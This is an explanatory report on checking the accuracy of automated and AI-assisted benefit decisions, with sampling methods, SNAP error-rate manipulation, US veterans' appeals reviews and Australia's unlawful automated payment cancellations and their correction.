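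Florida paid the largest of these amounts, $17.5 million, according to Florida Trend's *State to pay $17.5 million for improper reporting of SNAP benefits*. Mississippi paid about $5 million, the Northside Sun reported. The consultant and her company agreed to pay $751,571 to settle the allegations against them, according to the Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*.

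Dropping cases can be an especially effective way to lower the reported error rate. Suppose a state samples 1,000 households with equal benefits, and 60 of them should have received nothing, so its error rate is 6%. If the state fails to complete 20 of those 60 reviews, the rate becomes 40 ÷ 980, or 4.1%. The regulations increase a state's rate for unfinished reviews only if it completes less than 98% of its sample, and this state has completed exactly 98%. The correction formula would not account for the dropped cases either, because federal reviewers draw their subsample from completed cases.

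An agency checking its own AI system should therefore have somebody outside the programme draw the sample and approve every dropped case. Reviewers should examine every case equally thoroughly, whether or not it looks wrong at first. A one-tier system, in which only federal or outside reviewers do the work, would go further. The inspector general wanted USDA to consider one, and the Food and Nutrition Service agreed to look into it but cited a 1989 Urban Institute study, which predates states' hiring of these consultants. The study found no strong evidence that a one-tier system would change error rates and estimated that it would cost the federal government 16% more.

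### How many AI-assisted decisions to check

The sample size depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For a simple random sample and 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here n is the number of decisions to check, p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error, both as decimals.

| Margin of error | If about 5% are wrong | If about 10% are wrong |
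|---|---|---|
| ±3 percentage points | 203 | 385 |
| ±2 percentage points | 457 | 865 |
| ±1 percentage point | 1,825 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The total number of decisions makes little difference unless the sample includes a large share of them, so an agency with 4 million decisions needs to check only slightly more cases than one with 40,000.

The formula breaks down when errors are very rare. If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each case has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agency that made 40,000 decisions could therefore have got 400 wrong and still have found no errors in its sample. As a rule of thumb, after zero errors in n cases, the upper limit on the true error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

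### Sampling overrides and accepted outputs separately

Suppose an agency made 40,000 decisions with the help of software, and reviewers overrode the software's output in 800 of them. A simple random sample of 400 decisions would contain about eight overrides, far too few to judge whether overrides are usually right.

A stratified sample solves this by drawing separately from each group. The agency checks 200 of the 800 overrides and 200 of the 39,200 accepted outputs. It then weights each sampled decision by the number of decisions it represents, which is 4 for an override (800 ÷ 200) and 196 for an acceptance (39,200 ÷ 200).

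| | Decisions | Checked | Final decision wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 200 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Accepted outputs | 39,200 | 200 | 10 | 196 | 1,960 |
| Total | 40,000 | 400 | 70 | | 2,200 |

The estimated error rate is 2,200 ÷ 40,000, or 5.5%. Dividing the 70 errors by the 400 checked cases would give 17.5%, which is misleading because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only 2% of decisions.

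Overrides were wrong 30% of the time, compared with 5% for accepted outputs. But reviewers had accepted the output in almost nine in ten of the wrong decisions, so an agency that studied only its overrides would miss most of its errors.

If the only possible results are grant and refuse, the same sample gives the reviewers' catch rate. A wrong override then means the system was right, so reviewers changed about 240 correct outputs to wrong ones and corrected about 560 wrong ones. They missed about 1,960 other errors. The system was therefore wrong about 2,520 times, and the reviewers' catch rate was 22%. Their false override rate was 0.6%, or 240 of the 37,480 correct outputs. Review reduced the number of errors from 2,520 to 2,200, a small improvement for the effort of looking at 40,000 cases.

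The catch rate is the least certain of these estimates. Ten errors in 200 accepted cases are consistent with a true error rate of about 3% to 9% for that group, and that uncertainty alone would put the catch rate anywhere from 14% to 34%.

But stratifying makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 400, because the agency has checked fewer of the accepted cases that make up nearly all its work. Checking 100 overrides and 300 accepted outputs would reduce the overall margin to about 2.4 points and still provide useful information about overrides. Agencies can also stratify by language, region or type of claim, but every extra group needs enough cases of its own.

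### When software picks the cases to check

Facing the new charges, states are buying AI to find payment errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes them as spending millions of dollars on untested systems. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

Nevada uses monthly risk scores to choose which benefit decisions staff should re-examine. The supplier, SAS (2026), says staff found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. Washington State's human services department has proposed a pilot in which AI would flag cases for people to review but not decide eligibility, according to TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026).

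Michigan's health department uses AI to check SNAP cases before it pays benefits. In March 2026, a senior official told state senators that the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months, and that about 1,500 of them had found more than $150,000 in potential errors (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on applications that are complicated or come from people whose first language is not English. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) also reported concerns based on earlier automation failures in the state.

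Choosing risky cases to check is a sensible use of staff time. If a tool can find a group in which 30% of payments are wrong, checking that group will correct many more errors than checking cases at random. But the money found in flagged cases doesn't show how many errors the tool missed or how many correct payments it delayed.

To estimate how many errors a tool misses, an agency needs to review a random sample of the cases the tool did not flag. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 of 40,000 cases and reviewers find errors in 300 of them, or 30%. They also check 300 random cases from the other 39,000 and find nine errors, or 3%. That suggests about 1,170 errors among the unflagged cases, so the tool found only 300 of about 1,470 errors, or about 20%.

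The random part of the sample also prevents the tool from being trained only on cases it selected. If staff check only large families because the tool rates them as risky, they will find errors only in large families, and those findings will seem to confirm the rating when the tool is updated. Underpayments need particular attention because a state that ranks cases by the money it might save has little reason to look for people who received too little.

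A change in a state's error rate is poor evidence of its AI's effect. Florida's legislature provided $4 million for machine-learning review of SNAP decisions. The state's preliminary error rate had risen to 14.61% by May 2026, before the department signed the contract on 11 September, so the software cannot have caused the increase. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports the increase and says the effort appears to have raised the rate instead of lowering it. Members of Congress had already questioned the speed of the purchase, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

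A falling rate would be just as hard to interpret. The Cato Institute reports that preliminary rates for fiscal year 2026 were lower than the year before in 38 states and the District of Columbia. Indiana's fell from 9.77% to 6.06% after the state added alerts for common mistakes and funded 65 positions for a team that checks cases before payment. USDA has not verified these figures, and given what happened after 2010, it should check the largest falls carefully. To test an AI tool, a state could use it in a random half of its offices and compare their error rates with those of the other half.

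Whoever runs a tool like this should not know which households are in the quality control sample. If staff corrected those cases first, the estimated error rate would fall, but most households would not benefit.

### Reviewers who do not see the system output

SNAP's reviewers see the original file, including the caseworker's calculation. Reviewers of AI-assisted decisions should ideally start without seeing the system's output or the first official's decision. A wrong output could mislead them into missing the error, just as wrong suggestions misled caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment.

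To hide the software's output from the reviewer, someone else has to remove the score from the file, along with any notes or letters that reveal it. The reviewer works out the answer and locks it before seeing what the software and the official concluded. The reviewer can then establish whether any error came from a wrong fact, a wrong rule or a bad prediction, but should record the reason for any change to the locked answer.

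Reviewers make mistakes too, so two of them should judge some of the same cases separately. When errors are rare, the percentage of cases on which they agree can overstate how reliably they find errors. Suppose two reviewers check 100 decisions. They agree that 88 are correct and four are wrong, and each finds four errors that the other does not. They agree on 92% of the decisions, but on only four of the 12 in which either found an error.

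Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer called 8% of the decisions wrong, so they would agree about 85% of the time by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). They actually agreed 92% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An agency with a similar result should clarify its standard for calling a decision wrong before publishing an error rate. For discretionary decisions, it should ask reviewers whether a reasonable official could lawfully have made the decision, not whether they would have made it themselves.

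### How often to sample

Drawing cases every month, as SNAP does, spreads the work and covers seasonal changes, such as income from holiday jobs. It also means errors from a faulty software update will start to appear in the sample within weeks.

A single month's sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. With 85 cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is more than plus or minus 6 percentage points. Even Florida's cumulative rate rose only from 14.49% in March to 14.61% in May, a far smaller change than chance alone could produce. Agencies should combine several months of data before inferring a trend, and draw an extra sample whenever the software, the cut-off or the law it applies changes.

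They should also decide in advance which cases they may leave out. After the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, APHSA, an association of state and local human services agencies, asked USDA to remove all October and November cases from the 2026 sample. States had received late guidance in those months, and it seems unfair to charge them for errors they could not avoid. But households may still have received the wrong amount. An agency in that position could publish error rates with and without the disrupted months, and use the second rate only to decide who should pay.

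## Correcting wrong decisions: US veterans' appeals and Australian welfare payments

US states know the error rate for SNAP, but knowing it does not correct anyone's benefit. Agencies also hope that checking decisions will improve them, and when they find a mistake they have to correct it for everyone it affected. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals spent years reviewing a random sample of its draft decisions, with no noticeable effect on how those decisions fared in court. In Australia, two agencies took 17 months to learn that they were cancelling jobseekers' payments unlawfully, and almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

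### Random reviews of veterans' appeals

The Board is part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the department's decision on a claim, usually for disability compensation. A veteran who loses can appeal to the independent Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court occasionally reverses the Board's decision, but far more often it remands the case, which means sending it back for the Board to decide again.

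*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 Board of Veterans' Appeals cases from 2003 to 2016. In those years the Board randomly picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts before the Board issued them. If they found a legal error, such as an inadequate explanation, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

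The Board chose the drafts for review at random, so a later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases should reflect the effect of the review. The researchers found that veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and the court sent them back about as often. The study included enough cases to make a large undetected benefit unlikely.

This comparison cannot detect lessons that judges took from the memoranda and applied to all their work, because those would have improved both groups. But years later the court was still remanding about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, so any such lessons seem to have had little effect.

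### Why the reviews had so little effect

The reviewers found faulty reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers. Suppose the court had faulted the reasoning in 300 of 600 appealed decisions. At one-sixth of that rate, the reviewers would have flagged 50. Even if judges had rewritten all 50 perfectly, the court would still have sent back at least 250.

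When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had called error-free, the court sent back about three-quarters of those decisions. As with the aged-care reviews, this share is not the error rate for all decisions, because veterans choose which ones to appeal.

The researchers concluded that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". A 1993 law requires federal agencies to report on their performance, and the Board used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate of 91% to 95%. Recording more errors could help more veterans but would lower the Board's published rate. Ho explained at a symposium, recorded in ACUS's *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), that using the reviews both to correct errors and to report performance led the reviewers' standard to drift away from the court's.

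David Ames, a co-author of the study who had been in charge of the reviews, describes the accuracy rate as "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy. A measure this steady may not be sensitive enough to show whether the faster work lowered quality.

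The Board offered a partial defence in a reply to Congress's auditor. Most remands come from agreements between the veteran's side and the department's lawyers, which a court clerk then approves. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, and veterans leave more than 92% of the Board's decisions unappealed. A remand does not prove that the veteran should have won, but court officials told the auditor that these agreements generally involve an admission that the department made a mistake or needs more information. Unappealed decisions can also be wrong, and according to Ho, the Board's own reviewers found fairly high error rates in them.

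An agency that reviews AI-assisted decisions could easily repeat the Board's mistake. If it promises that reviewers will find fewer than 5% of decisions wrong, everyone involved has a reason to interpret "wrong" narrowly. It would be safer if an outside team estimated the error rate for publication and the agency's own reviewers corrected drafts without a target for how few errors they find.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) suggests that an agency may need to reconsider its reviewers' standard if decisions they call error-free come back from appeal as often as unreviewed ones. The Board could have made this comparison itself with data it already had.

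### Corrections that may not reach the veteran

The Board later changed its review process, but GAO's audit report *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) still found serious gaps. Reviewers checked about 300 draft decisions a month and counted only errors they considered "undebatable". Most of the review team and its chief had to agree before a judge received any feedback. The judge could then ignore it, and the Board did not track whether anyone had corrected the error before the decision went out.

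In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From this sample, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained errors, although judges may have fixed some in time. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and no one checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

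A reviewer's memorandum therefore helps the veteran only if the correction appears in the decision the veteran receives, the same weakness as an override that a supervisor can cancel. By June 2024 the Board required judges to say in writing whether they accepted the feedback and were addressing the error. Other agencies could easily copy this improvement, though someone should also compare the draft with the issued decision. GAO's 2024 updates still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

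An agency that reviews draft decisions can correct mistakes before they harm anyone. But if it checks 5% of its drafts, it can directly correct at most about 5% of its errors. To reduce the rest, it has to find out what caused them.

### When "must" became "may"

The Australian case began with software that was never updated to reflect a change in the law. Many people who receive unemployment payments have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has recorded when they fail to do so and imposed penalties. After repeated failures, a person could have their payment cancelled, go without it for four weeks and have to reapply.

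Before April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they found that the person had persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. A penalty might not be appropriate if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day.

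| Question | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | What happened from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decides | An official decided |
| If not, should the payment be cancelled? | Cancellation or reduction is compulsory | An official decides | The software cancelled it automatically |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The software cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that the recipient had no reasonable excuse for a failure. An official had looked at every case, so the process appeared to include human judgement, but nobody had made the decision Parliament had added.

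The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which sets the policy, had told Services Australia, which makes the payments, that the change was meant to support existing practice. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later, the department emailed to say it had identified no effects on Services Australia, and the agency raised no further concerns. Within the department, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant.

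### Seventeen months to find the error, ten to stop it

Neither agency's quality checks found the problem. The employment department tested its software against its own business rules, which had not changed. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation and policy, but both agencies believed that automatic cancellation had that support. Reviewers could have checked every file and passed them all, because they were applying the wrong standard. The veterans' Board's checks had the same kind of weakness.

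Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, without a public announcement, and told the Ombudsman only in late November.

The software cancelled payments for 964 people between April 2022 and the pause. Another 45 people lost payments under a related provision after the department's head decided to pause cancellations. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly, there were about 36 a month, so the ten-month delay affected roughly 350 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted as soon as it heard of the risk, but found that it should have acted once it had the draft advice.

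A pause would have done little harm by comparison. Some people whom officials could lawfully have penalised would have kept a payment that was already below the poverty line.

### Repaying the jobseekers

The department told the Ombudsman that it was reviewing each cancellation, and that it and Services Australia were contacting the people affected and arranging compensation. It did not give a total for these payments. Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of separate software faults, which had wrongly moved people into the penalty stage or kept them there too long.

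It is not obvious what each of the 964 people should receive. The cancellations were unlawful because no official had considered whether to make them, but an official who had might still have cancelled some of the payments. Reviewing each case takes this into account, but requires reconstructing each person's circumstances from as long as three years ago.

The alternative is to repay everyone. The Ombudsman's report lists payment rates of A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight for most people on the main benefit. At those rates, four weeks' payments for 964 people would total roughly A$1.4 million to A$1.6 million, before any interest or compensation for other losses. Anyone who was slow to reapply would have lost more. For sums this small, repaying everyone seems better than making people wait for individual reviews, some of which would depend on evidence that no longer exists.

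The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, which the agencies accepted:

- keep these cancellations paused until the law, policies and software agree
- issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament had required in 2022
- state who must check automated systems when the law changes
- train staff each year in making lawful decisions, including how to use discretion
- test continuously whether the system complies with the law
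- prepare a plan for finding and correcting errors, with the option of correcting many cases at once
- fix automation errors that could harm vulnerable people quickly, and tell the Ombudsman promptly.

When the report came out in August 2025, the cancellations were still paused, and the department had also paused payment reductions and some other penalties. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft more than three years after Parliament required it. After a review, the consultancy Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The Ombudsman had begun a second investigation, which would also examine whether the plan to compensate people was appropriate.

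Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, shows how large a late correction can become. It averaged people's annual income across fortnights and used the result to claim that they owed money to the welfare system. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The jobseeker cancellations show that involving an official is not enough if the software makes the decision that needs judgement.

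### What to do after finding an error

These cases support the following order of work:

1. Stop the affected step.
2. Repair the case that revealed the error.
3. Search for everyone with the same fault.
4. Restore what they lost without requiring an application.
5. Fix the rule or the software.
6. Amend the decision-rights matrix and draw a new sample.

The matrix should already name an official who can stop the automated step on the strength of a credible warning, without waiting for final legal advice. If the software takes something away from people, the agency can usually switch that function off. If it grants benefits, switching it off would leave applicants with nothing, so officials have to make those decisions until the software is fixed. Either way, someone should run a test case to confirm that the pause works, as the 45 later cancellations in Australia show.

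The person who revealed the error should have their own case repaired without waiting for the full search to finish. The repair also has to cover the consequences of the wrong decision. An Australian jobseeker who came back after a cancellation returned to the start of the penalty stage, so repaying the money without correcting the record would have left that person closer to another penalty.

A look-back review searches past decisions for everyone affected by an error. It should start from the cause, because different people may have suffered different effects. For the jobseekers this was simple, since the fault affected every cancellation under one provision from April 2022. If a formula was wrong, the agency can rerun old cases with the corrected version, provided it kept the original inputs and outputs. It should then check a random sample of the cases the search did not pick out, to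 see whether anyone was missed.

**Restoring what people lost.** Ho, Marcus and Ray advise agencies not to rely only on the people harmed by errors to seek corrections. Many of those people may never ask for a review, as with the aged-care assessments. The agency has the records, so it should work out what it owes, pay it and explain why. It may need to ask for current bank details, but nobody should have to prove again that they were entitled to the money.

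**Fixing the cause.** When the employment department repaired two early software faults, it created a third, which wrongly gave 73 people a total of 99 penalties. An agency should therefore test a repair on past cases that were decided correctly as well as those decided wrongly, and work out the correct answers from the statute. It may also need to clarify the rule itself, as the US Social Security Administration did when it found that ambiguous policy had caused some of its judges' persistent errors.

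A matrix for the Australian system should have separate rows for deciding whether an excuse is reasonable and whether to cancel the payment. After the process is repaired, the agency should sample new decisions, because the old sample came from the previous process. The reviewers also need to know which error to look for.

The order can change because an agency may be able to fix a simple software fault within a day, before it has found everyone affected. But it should not postpone payments until the new software is ready. Correction was slow after another Australian error. Services Australia unlawfully divided people's wages between payment fortnights from about 2003 to 2020, and Austaxpolicy reports that the Ombudsman later found the agencies should have made more progress in identifying and addressing the effects. The Ombudsman advised any agency in this position to promptly assess the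 scale of the error, consider every option for correcting past decisions and explain any delays to the people affected.

### When one error should trigger a full search

One wrong decision justifies a full search for similar errors if its cause could have affected other people in the same way. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that proper sampling helps agencies separate random errors from systematic ones. A typing slip is usually random, while a faulty formula repeats the same mistake for everyone with similar inputs. The table lists suggested responses to each situation.

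| Cause of the error | What to search |
|---|---|
| Faulty rule, formula, software or standard letter | Every case it could have affected since it came into use |
| Bad data from another system | Every case that used those data |
| Guidance that several officials misread | An extra sample, then every case if the error recurs |
| One official's slip | An extra sample of that official's similar cases |
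| Unknown | As for a software fault, until somebody has ruled that out |

The agency can check whether software caused the error by entering the same facts again. If the same wrong result appears, the fault is in something that other cases share. A single test could have exposed the fault in the Australian system. A tester could have recorded a failure to meet requirements for an invented jobseeker who had no reasonable excuse but whose payment an official might still want to continue. The software would have cancelled the payment without referring the case to an official.

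The number of times an error appears in a sample is a poor guide to whether to search for other cases. One error in a random sample of 400 from 40,000 decisions suggests about 100 errors in total, but the true number could be anywhere from a handful to more than 500. A software fault that affects only people with a rare kind of income might appear once in the sample even if it harmed all of them.

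An extra sample can also falsely reassure reviewers. If an official made one serious error and reviewers find no others in 50 similar cases, up to about 6% of that official's cases could still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for parking permits, but the agency should check every similar case if a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or a person without any income.

The strongest objection to full searches is that they take staff away from people waiting for new decisions. Reading 40,000 files for half an hour each would take 20,000 hours. But when the fault is in software, a database query can often narrow the search to a few hundred files. For example, it could select only the cancellations made under a single provision. If no query can identify the affected cases, the agency can start with the groups most likely to have suffered serious harm and use random samples to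 decide how many more files to review.
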